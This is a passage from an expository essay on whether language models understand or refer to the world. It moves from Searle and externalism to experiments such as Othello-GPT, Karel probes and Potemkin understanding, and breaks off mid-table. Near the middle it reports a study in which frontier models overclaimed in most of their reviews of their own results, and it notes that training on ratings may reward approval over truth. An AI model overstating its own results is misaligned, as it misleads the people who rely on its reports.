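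By 1991 Fodor had changed his objection. He now argued that a man who follows the instructions is not running the program, because each symbol has to cause the next step with nobody in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms. Fodor's earlier objection was better, though he could not say which connections were the right ones.

Putnam gave a reason to think that it doesn't matter what the man knows. In 1981 he imagined a brain in a vat, wired to a computer that produces a virtual world. The brain's language sounds like English, but he argued that its words "brain" and "vat" do not refer to brains or vats, because it has never had contact with either. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, which the speaker may know nothing about. If this view, called externalism, is correct, the man's ignorance of the camera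 does not prove that the robot's symbols fail to refer to what the camera records.

Searle resisted externalism and continued to connect meaning with consciousness, but he can defend the Chinese room without refuting externalism. Causal connections might settle what a symbol is about without making anyone understand it. A photograph of Alan Turing, for example, is a picture of Turing even if everyone who sees it thinks it shows somebody else, and the photograph has no understanding of him.

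The original robot reply does not support the view that a model trained only on text understands, since its supporters agreed that the computer in the room did not understand. Putnam's brain-in-a-vat example seems to count equally against such a model, which has had no more contact with vats than the brain has. But the model's training text comes from people, some of whom have seen vats, whereas the brain's signals come from a computer.

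### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a text-only model's words may refer to things in the world. Their argument draws on the difference between two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail in that shape. In the other, a student called Luke texts the sentence. The trail doesn't refer to anybody, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

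Luke knows almost nothing about Peano. He has read one article about him, a single sentence that wrongly credits Peano with something Gödel did. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel. It refers to Peano because Luke picked up the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano. Saul Kripke made this account of names famous in the 1970s. Putnam added that ordinary speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, because "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

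Suppose a language model trained on the article that Luke read now produces the same sentence. Bender and Koller would say that the model had access only to form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the training text also has a history, which can determine what a word refers to even if the user, like Luke, has no access to it. They therefore think the main question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They do not claim to have settled this, but they point out that today's chatbots interact with people much as other speakers do.

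They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined our community and is referring to Peano, though he has never encountered anything that people write about.

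The example shows that isolation from the world does not rule out reference. It supports the claim about language models less strongly, because Izzy is human and evidently wants to get out. People may accept that his words refer because they already assume he has a mind, an assumption they would question for the model.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Bender and Koller can keep most of their argument. As Mandelkern and Linzen note, the 2020 argument was about whether a model can learn how words relate to meanings, while theirs is about whether the model's words have that relation. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts because of the islanders who used the word before him, even though he still could not build the catapult. Searle could also accept the conclusion. He distinguished the original intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of written sentences,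 which mean something only because people interpret them, and he would say the model's words are like those in a book. Mandelkern and Linzen think Luke's message would mean something even if nobody interpreted it, but they leave open whether a model itself refers to anything when its words do.

### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the sceptics a better reply. They accept that someone can use the name "Aristotle" without any causal contact with Aristotle. But they argue that words have literal meaning only when a speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have those intentions.

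Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window. She believes it is a bat, the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they will take her to mean that. If their interpretation determined what she said, she would have said something true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. Her intention seems to have determined what she said, even though nobody interpreted her that way.

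The history of the word "bat" does not determine which meaning applies on this occasion, because both meanings have a history. If Sita were only repeating a remark she had overheard, she could rely on the original speaker's intention. But a model's sentence usually draws on text by many people, so there is no single speaker whose intention could determine its meaning.

Pronouns and words like "tall" can also leave a sentence's meaning open. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. A boy of 130 centimetres is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to all words. Any sound or mark could mean anything under some convention, so a speaker's intention has to determine which convention applies. When Sita says that there is something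 in the boot, she may be speaking British English about a car or Canadian English about footwear.

The extension is less convincing than the examples. If nothing determines which woman was wearing the glasses, the sentence is indeterminate on that point, but it may still mean that somebody was wearing red glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that Sita can't use "boot" to mean part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. So the community helps determine some of the meaning that the argument attributes to the speaker.

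The larger question is what counts as an intention. Sita's intention matters because it is a state that favours one meaning and leads her to say what she does. A model that has been discussing caves may have an internal state that makes it go on to mention wings rather than cricket. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to use a word as the community does, like a small child's. They leave open whether a model could have one, and acknowledge that someone might require the model to have consciousness or its own goals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the necessary attitudes, partly because of how models process information and partly because they are trained only on text. Most current products are trained on more than text, so the second reason now applies to few of them.

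### Libraries, librarians and the "whole hog"

A model's words could also refer to things even if the model is not a speaker. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians. A library has no beliefs or intentions, but it contains meaningful sentences because people wrote them. A librarian, who has both, can also say something new and mean it.

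Lederman and Mahowald partly defend the library view. They argue that new sentences are not a problem in themselves, since they can inherit their meaning from the human writing in the model's training data. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald hold that models do not belong to our communities of speakers, but that their words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible. This would explain why training on shuffled letters would not work just as well. A text-only model's words would then have meaning whether or not the model understands anything, and Searle could agree with most of that.

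New names are harder for the library view to explain. Suppose a model invents a name for something nobody has named before and keeps using it. No earlier writer used that name for that thing, so there is no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald point out that beliefs and intentions would explain such cases, and that some philosophers credit a system with these whenever doing so explains its behaviour well. McCarthy's remarks about thermostats are in the same spirit. A defender of Bender could answer that the user makes the new name refer by reading and adopting it. That is plausible when a person uses the name too, but less so when a program invents a name for one of its own files and later uses it to find the file.

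Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which argues that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. Their 2021 book had argued from externalism that an AI system's words can refer. The 2025 work starts instead from what people observe when they use a chatbot, such as that it answers questions. They argue that answering a question takes knowledge, that knowledge takes belief, and so on for the other mental states, though they leave out consciousness. Their argument depends on what a system can do, not on how it learned, so it would also apply to a text-only model that behaved the same way.

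Bender and Nanna Inie reject the starting point, because they deny that these systems actually answer questions. They would say that Cappelen and Dever described a machine in human terms and then inferred from that description that it has a mind. For example, it would be natural to say that ELIZA asked the woman about her boyfriend, but nobody would infer that it wanted to know. Cappelen and Dever can reply that ELIZA fails as soon as the conversation becomes demanding, while a current model succeeds at many related tasks. This difference is real, but it is evidence about how well the model uses information, and Searle already granted that his room performs perfectly.

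### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain how a model's internal states could be about the world, without assuming that the model has intentions or a mind. They adapt Harnad's symbol grounding problem to neural networks, which work with lists of numbers called vectors. They ask what could make any of these numbers about dogs, for example, if the model turns words into numbers and those into other numbers.

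They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects, in the case of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Referential | The representation and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The representation and stored sights, sounds or movements |
| Relational | The representation and others, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' ways of using the word |
| Epistemic | The representation and a store of facts about dogs |

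Only referential grounding connects the word "dog" to actual dogs. The other kinds connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them came to be about something. Connecting a word to a picture has the same limitation, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière reject Harnad's own solution as incomplete. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

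They set two conditions for reference. A state must carry information about a thing, and it must have the right history of selection. The second condition is meant to explain how a state can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it. Certain cells in the brain's visual system, however, evolved to detect edges, so if they fire when there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

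A text-only model can meet the information condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and their thoughts about it are connected to it through other people's reports. The model's training text consists largely of people's reports about the world, which can connect the model to things in the same way.

The history condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the sentence is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. When raters prefer accurate answers, training keeps the internal states that help produce them, and accuracy depends on the world. They think text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in board games, where tracking the position helps a model predict legal moves. So they would grant reference to many chatbots that have never processed a picture, but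 would grant it to a model with no post-training only tentatively and in narrow areas.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine's words to have meaning. CLIP, an early system, learned to match pictures with captions, but they argue that this training did not give it the function of describing the world correctly. In SayCan, a language model broke an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot acted in the real world, but its successes and failures were not used to train the language model. They see more promise in newer robots, whose training combines perception and action and preserves the states that help the robot succeed.

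The argument from human ratings has a gap. Raters sometimes like wrong answers, so the states that training preserves may have the function of tracking what people will approve of rather than what is true. Training on answers that have been checked for correctness is a better basis for the argument, but it teaches a model mostly about programs and numbers, and it is not obvious that this would help the word "dog" refer to dogs.

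A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's own summary of their paper objected, in Searle's spirit, that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more complicated causes changes nothing. This would be a fair objection to a claim about understanding, but the two philosophers make a claim about reference. The objection overlooks their second condition for reference, which is about history and not only correlation.

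Many products now combine one or more models with a memory, a search tool and a way of running code. It is unclear whether any meaning in the output belongs to the model, to one component or to the whole system. Much the same question arises in the systems reply, about the man in the Chinese room and his ledger.

A model's internal states might not represent the same things as human concepts. Training might preserve a state because it tracks a category that is useful for prediction but that people have no word for. The two causal accounts could then conflict over a single output. If a model belongs to our community of speakers, its word "elm" refers to elms regardless of its internal states, but the state that produced the word might represent something else. Similarly, people who can't tell elms from beeches can use the word "elm" correctly in a sentence without having a concept that picks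 out elms.

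## Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller argued that text does not contain enough information for a system to learn what it means, and Piantadosi and Hill replied that text might contain enough. Mathematics and experiments can settle part of this disagreement. Researchers have proved what an ideal learner could extract from certain kinds of text. They have also trained models on written records of small artificial worlds and then looked for representations of those worlds inside the models.

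### What assertions give away

Unit tests, such as an assertion that `add(2, 3)` equals 5, were the weak point in Bender and Koller's Java example. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much meaning a learner could acquire from such assertions. The learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. It must give each expression an internal label so that comparing two labels shows whether the expressions are equal. The learner has an advantage over a language model, which cannot make queries and has only the assertions that programmers happened to write.

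Suppose a language contains only whole numbers and plus signs. To label "2+6", the learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals "2+6". The first that does is "8", so that becomes the label. "4+4" gets the same label, so the learner can tell that the two sums are equal. Merrill and colleagues proved that this method works for every language in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs.

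In most languages, an expression's meaning can depend on its context. A variable called `x` can be 2 in one program and 5 in another, and "she" refers to different women. The proof fails for such languages, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of short Python programs that no learner can always interpret correctly. Each program checks whether some number *n* is less than *M*, where *M* is fixed but unknown and may be infinite. A learner that has tried every *n* up to a million and always got "true" still cannot tell whether *M* is infinite or 1,000,001, and testing more numbers leaves the same uncertainty about a larger *M*.

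Merrill and colleagues say that this strengthens Bender and Koller's claim about assertions. The proof shows that assertions don't always determine meaning, but the difficulty has little to do with text. An expert in Python who had not been told *M* could not answer either, and no finite set of observations would help. The standard is also very strict, because the learner must never be wrong. If *n* cannot exceed a million, about twenty questions are enough, since each one can halve the range in which *M* might lie. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only artificial languages.

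### Two cats

Ordinary writing contains few explicit assertions of equality, but writers usually try to tell readers something new. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) used this habit to prove a result about entailment that favours the other side. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", if "a cat" means at least one cat.

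The proof assumes speakers who choose what to say by weighing how much it tells the listener against how long it is. Merrill and colleagues call them Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described principles of this kind. Such a speaker gains nothing by adding "I have a cat" to "I have two cats", just as she gains nothing by saying "I have a cat" twice. So if *x* entails *y*, saying *y* after *x* is exactly as pointless as repeating *y*. For these speakers, *x* entails *y* if and only if:

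p(*x*, *y*) / p(*x*, end) = p(*y*, *y*) / p(*y*, end)

Here p(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*, and p(*x*, end) is the probability that it consists of *x* alone. The counts below are invented to show how the test works.

| *x* | *y* | *x* then *y* | *x* alone | *y* then *y* | *y* alone | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have a cat | 20 | 2,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
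| I have a cat | I have two cats | 500 | 5,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In the first row the two sides are equal, so the test finds an entailment. In the second row they differ by a factor of ten, because "I have two cats" adds information for someone who has only heard about one. The test correctly finds no entailment there, and it uses only the frequencies of sentences.

Counting sentences would not work in practice. Merrill and colleagues estimated that the method would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences to handle sentences of four words, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and about 10¹⁷ to handle sentences of ten words. A language model might do better, because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. In a toy language with seven expressions and three possible situations, a simple model separated entailed pairs from others better than raw counts did. But Merrill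 and colleagues doubted that real language models would do the same. The test requires the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row, and people do this so rarely that training does little to make a model's estimate of it accurate.

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models ranging from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled. The models' probabilities revealed entailment well above chance, though far from perfectly, and on the general collections of pairs, models that predicted text better tended to do better. But the test worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. The theory says that people avoid sentences that follow from what they have just said, whereas the models rated such sentences as more likely.

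People repeat themselves more often than Gricean speakers would. Merrill and colleagues sampled books, news, reviews and other writing, and found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. For Gricean speakers, the figure would be at most about 0.001%. One reviewer, annoyed to find a lemon in a beer, added "Not an orange- a lemon." Other writers gave their reasons before stating the conclusion.

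The reversal is a problem for the 2022 theory of how meaning affects text, but the results are still evidence that meaning does affect text. Shared words, which BERT relied on in the tests that Bender and Koller cited, are unlikely to be the full explanation, because some of the pairs keep the wording almost constant. For example, "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", and the reversed test worked better than the original on pairs of this type. The original test worked better on pairs that differed in "and" and "or", and nobody has fully explained why.

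Even a perfect test for entailment would leave out a large part of meaning. If we swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout the language, "I have two dogs" would still entail "I have a dog". A learner could therefore know how sentences are related by entailment without knowing which word refers to which animal.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The proofs concern what text contains. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello to find out what a network learns from text. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the legal moves depend on the whole position.

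The model, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves from 20 million games, with each move picked at random from the legal ones. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It was given no description of the board, its layout or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

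Li and colleagues checked that the model had not memorised games. They chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the model again. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for the state of the board using a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white. Its lowest error rate was about 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The comparison is necessary because a powerful probe might work out the position by itself from a record of the moves. Some record of the moves also survives in the untrained network, so a probe that could do this should have done better there.

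Even if the board can be read from the model's internal state, it could be a by-product that the model never uses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a story. While you play Othello, an unseen listener calls out moves, nearly all of them legal. You then discover two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. The listener seems to consult the seeds, and you can test this by swapping one for the other kind and seeing whether the calls change.

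Li and colleagues altered the network's internal activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that can never arise in a legal game, so the model could not have been recalling similar games and was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

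Oddly, only a fairly complicated probe could read the board accurately. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, was right about 75% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe trained to detect "mine" and "yours" was right 99.6% of the time. They could then change a disc's owner in the network's record of the board by adding a single list of numbers to its activity at each layer, and the resulting moves had an average of 0.10 errors.

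They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes arrived at the legal moves before it had finished working out the position, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, a shortcut may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably uses both the board and a shortcut.

Newer work suggests that the result extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven models had learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

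Othello-GPT is good evidence against the 2021 paper's claim that a language model's text is not based on any model of the world, if the claim is meant to cover everything trained by prediction. It is weaker evidence about English, because each line of its training text was a complete and accurate record of a game with strict rules, while people writing English leave things out, make mistakes and lie. The moves were also random, so no player intended anything by them, and the model cannot have recovered the communicative intents that Bender and Koller had in mind.

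Newman's point about the pebbles applies here. If a building had 64 windows whose lights turned red or green by the rules of Othello, a model trained on lists of the windows would be identical to Othello-GPT. If the model's states are about Othello rather than the windows, something besides the structure must make them so.

### Programs for a robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) ran an experiment much closer to the Java test. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid. The robot can step forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. They trained a model on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and how each looked after the program ran.

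After training, Jin and Rinard gave the model new pairs of grids and had it write a program to turn one into the other. It wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. They wanted to know whether the model kept track of the robot while writing the program. The training text never showed the grids between the first command and the last, so the model had no examples of them to copy.

They trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. Combined over the three facts, the simplest probe was 63.2% accurate and the most powerful was 82.3% accurate. Accuracy rose during the second half of the model's training and closely tracked the model's ability to write correct programs.

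A powerful probe might work out the robot's path itself, by reading a list of commands stored in the model and tracing them step by step. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn right" meant "step forward", "step forward" meant "turn left", and so on. They calculated where the robot would go under the new meanings and trained new probes to read this from the same internal activity. If the model stored only a list of commands, the robot's path should have been as easy to read under the new meanings as under the old ones, but it was harder. The accuracy of a medium-power probe fell from 79.1% to 66.7%, and that of the most powerful one from 82.3% to 76.1%.

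So the model's internal activity fits the real meanings better, although a good probe can work out much of the rest. The experiment shows that this activity contains information about the robot, and the link with correct programs suggests that the model uses it. Unlike the Othello studies, however, the experiment did not test this directly by editing the model's internal states to see whether its programs would change.

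The text included inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller had excluded from the Java test. They would call the grids partial grounding, so the experiment does not refute their claim about pure code. But it does refute their claim that a learner can use unit tests only if its developers have equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard did not equip their model to interpret the grids. They trained it only to predict the next piece of text, like any language model, and it learned how the grids were related to the programs.

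Ordinary text is full of material like the grids. A recipe lists the ingredients and then describes the cake, and a match report ends with the score.

### Colour words

Games and robot programs are simpler than most things people talk about, so it is useful to test ordinary words too. Colour words suit such a test because scientists have measured how people see colour. The colour space CIELAB arranges colours in three dimensions according to human perception, with orange nearer to red than to blue. Jin and Rinard cite a 2021 study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared this arrangement with the internal representations of colour words in language models trained on text, including BERT, which had never processed an image. The study found that the two were geometrically aligned.

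This bears on Bender and Koller's photograph test, where a model has text and pictures with nothing to connect them. It suggests that the text and the pictures share some structure, so a learner might be able to match one with the other. But this kind of alignment doesn't show that a model uses the arrangement when it writes, whereas editing Othello-GPT's internal board showed that the model used it to predict moves. A simple explanation for the alignment is that people mention similar colours in similar contexts. This describes how the information gets into the text, so it doesn't count against learning from text.

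The model has no way to tell which sensation, or which wavelength of light, goes with "red", though a few examples might provide one. Li and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who found that suitable prompts could get language models to map words for colours and directions onto a grounded representation. Harnad thought that a small set of grounded words could support all the others. If a model has already learned the right arrangement of the colours from text, connecting two or three of them to the world may do much to connect the rest.

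### Good directions from a bad map

A probe can find a good representation of the world in a model whose overall picture of that world is incoherent. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this for navigation, games and logic puzzles. A model trained on taxi routes gave good directions, but no coherent street map would fit everything it produced.

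If most corners allow most turns, a model with a poor map of the streets will still usually suggest a legal one. Vafa and colleagues therefore used stricter tests based on a classic theorem about simple machines. If two routes lead to the same corner, the driver has the same options after either one, so a model with an accurate map should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different corners, the model should distinguish them by some later sequence of turns that is possible from only one of them. Models that did well on the usual tests did much worse on these.

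Vafa and colleagues found that a model with an incoherent map can fail when the task changes slightly. For example, a model that has learned which turns usually follow each other may be unable to find a detour that a driver who knows the streets could work out.

This does not necessarily contradict the Othello results. A probe measures how often a model represents the right position in a sample of games, while Vafa and colleagues ask whether everything the model would do is consistent with one set of rules. A model could get nearly every square right in ordinary games and still go wrong in unusual ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes may indicate a sound world model where there isn't one, and cites work that found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragmented. The paper uses adversarial sequences, inputs chosen to expose such faults,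 as a stricter check.

The same issue arises in science, where a theory can predict well and still be wrong about how the world works. In *Occam’s Razor and Bender and Koller’s Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) compares the octopus to early astronomers, who watched the sky without knowing why the objects in it moved. Many sets of rules would fit what they saw, just as many interpretations would fit the islanders' messages. Astronomers made progress partly by preferring simpler theories, and Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why the octopus could not do the same. Guerzhoy adds that Bender and Koller wrongly predicted that a pure language model could not learn arithmetic, and suggests that they underestimated how a learner's built-in preferences can lead it to a model of the world.

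The comparison has limits, one of which Guerzhoy points out. Astronomers could decide what to observe, while the octopus can only receive the messages that pass through the cable. Astronomers also knew they were looking at lights in the sky, whereas the octopus would first have to find out that the messages were about anything.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a trained model has learned a proposed theory. Researchers adapt the model separately to many small artificial data sets that fit the theory, then check whether it tends to fill in the missing cases as the theory predicts. A model trained on the paths of planets predicted orbits well, but it did not fill in the missing cases according to Newton's law of gravity.

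Like the astronomers who believed that the sun went round the earth, that model predicted well without finding the right theory. Those astronomers predicted the planets' movements by adding circles to circles, and for a time did so better than Copernicus. But later astronomers found the law of gravity by studying orbits, so the model's failure doesn't prove that the information was missing from its data.

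### Translation without translations

Bender and Koller had written that a system would seem to contradict them if it learned translation from unpaired collections of text in two languages and translated as well as a system trained on real translations.

Such systems rely on similarities between the two collections. In English, "cat" often occurs near "mouse" and "milk", and in French, "chat" often occurs near the words for mouse and milk. A system can arrange the words of each language according to which words they occur near, and rotate one arrangement until it fits the other. This gives it a rough dictionary. To improve, it translates a sentence into the other language and back, and adjusts itself to bring the result closer to the original.

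The method works because English and French speakers live in the same world and talk about many of the same things. It works less well when the languages are very different or the two collections cover different subjects. The early systems therefore only partly met Bender and Koller's condition. Current chatbots translate very well, but they aren't a clean test because text from the internet contains many real translations.

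If a system did meet the condition, Bender and Koller could still say that accurate translation does not require understanding, which is reasonable as a point about reference. Someone with a Chinese dictionary in Chinese and a Hungarian dictionary in Hungarian might eventually match the words in one to the words in the other and still not know what any of them stood for.

Bender and Koller's argument is less convincing as a point about communicative intent. English uses one word for the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball, but French uses different words. To translate "bat" correctly every time, a system has to respond to what the writer meant. If it learned to do so from texts that weren't paired with translations, those texts must contain a good deal of information about what people intend, contrary to what Bender and Koller argued.

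### What is left of the two premises

The evidence counts against the broad version of Bender's premise, that text can teach a system only about text. Probabilities learned from text partly reflect which sentences follow logically from others. A model trained on lists of moves can develop an internal representation of the board that controls its next move, and one trained on programs can develop a representation of what the programs do. None of these systems needed a camera, or a developer to explain what the symbols stood for. But the taxi and orbit models made good predictions without learning anything of this kind, so researchers have to check each model individually.

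These experiments do not refute a narrower version of the premise, that text alone cannot determine that "cat" refers to cats. In every one, the model learned a structure that could also belong to other things. How much this matters depends on the theory of meaning. On a conceptual role theory, the structure is a large part of what the words mean. If reference depends on a causal history, the connection to cats comes from the people who wrote the text, and the model could have it without having learned it. Bender and Koller can fairly say that neither is what they meant by learning the relation between words and intents.

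The best evidence also comes from small models that researchers trained for the purpose, since today's large products learn from much more than text.

None of these results can refute Searle's premise. He could do Othello-GPT's arithmetic by hand, including the part that keeps track of the board, without realising that he was playing a game. If someone told him to add an extra list of numbers halfway through, he would write down a move that suited a different position, but he would notice only a different symbol. He never claimed that a program must be simple inside, and he also denied that a simulated brain would understand. For him, finding a board or a map inside a program would show only what kind of program it is. To change his mind, someone would have to argue that using such a structure is a form of understanding, which a probe cannot establish.

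## Does a lack of understanding show in what a system does?

Searle supposed that his room gives perfect answers, so in his view no conversation could expose its lack of understanding. But Bender and Koller predicted in 2020 that systems trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Language models have since improved enough for people to check parts of this prediction.

### The bear and the sum

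In December 2019, Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear emergency from their octopus thought experiment. When they typed only the cry for help, GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They got better results by putting the question into a story, but the results varied greatly with the choice of characters. A survivalist suggested fetching a gun, or strapping the sticks to one's chest and running away. Crocodile Dundee, the hero of an Australian film comedy, said, "Just hug it and die." Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities people mention together with bears and sticks, but not what the prompt meant.

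Current chatbots handle both of the 2019 prompts easily. They add three and five correctly and give someone who meets a bear the advice a park ranger would give.

The sum is the more useful of the two, because Bender and Koller made a definite claim that it was beyond any pure language model. That claim failed two months before they presented their paper, when OpenAI released results for GPT-3 in May 2020. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and reported that it got all its two-digit additions right, and about 80% of three-digit ones, after seeing some worked examples in the prompt. Bender and Koller might say that the examples gave it a signal beyond pure form, as they said of "tl;dr", but the examples were a few lines of text, and OpenAI did not retrain the model on them.

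The bear advice is weaker evidence. The internet is full of advice about bears, and since 2020 it has also included Bender and Koller's paper, which prints the prompt. In the original story, A needed somebody to invent a weapon for a situation that nobody had discussed, so a fair test would need a problem that is new to the model.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) comes closer to this by using physics that conflicts with what the models learned in training. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, Decay World, changes the laws in four areas of physics at once. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the laws, state them, make predictions and review the results. In Decay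 World they had trouble with calculations that combined several areas. In every world they overclaimed in at least two-thirds of their reviews.

Overclaiming is a serious fault, but it differs from the octopus's failure to understand any of A's message. The experiment was also small, with each model making five attempts at each world, or 45 in all.

### Removing the clues

The 2019 tests of BERT were better designed than the bear prompt because each removed a particular explanation for the model's success. In the test that Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined, BERT had to choose which of two statements supported an argument. If the word "not" appears more often in the right statements than in the wrong ones, a system can score well by choosing statements that contain "not" and ignoring the argument. Niven and Kao added negated copies of the test items so that each word was equally common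 in right and wrong statements, and BERT then did no better than chance.

Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested BERT on pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where neither sentence follows from the other. Random guessing gets about half of such pairs right. BERT did worse because it usually relied on shared wording to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and for these pairs that clue always led to the wrong answer.

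A current chatbot easily handles the judge and the lawyer, but that isn't strong evidence either, since old test questions and discussions of them end up in training text. The testing method has held up better than the results. A researcher who suspects a shortcut can build a test in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and see whether the score drops. Bender and Koller recommended analysing a system's successes as thoroughly as its errors. They added that if a system matches the answer key more often than people agree with each other, the test probably contains clues unrelated to meaning.

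### Potemkin understanding

The best recent case for hidden gaps in understanding comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

On one account, exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways, and a well-chosen set of questions can rule out all of them. A haiku, for example, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can detect the mistake with one or two questions.

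To make this exact, let *X* be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* from *X* to {0, 1} that marks each string as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which:

if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

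A person who answers every question in *S* correctly must therefore understand the concept. But this holds only for interpretations in *F*ₕ. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it can pass the exam and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. A high exam score may therefore be weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a student.

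In their main experiment, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether each model could apply the concepts it had correctly defined.

| Task | Example | Failures after a correct definition |
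|---|---|---|
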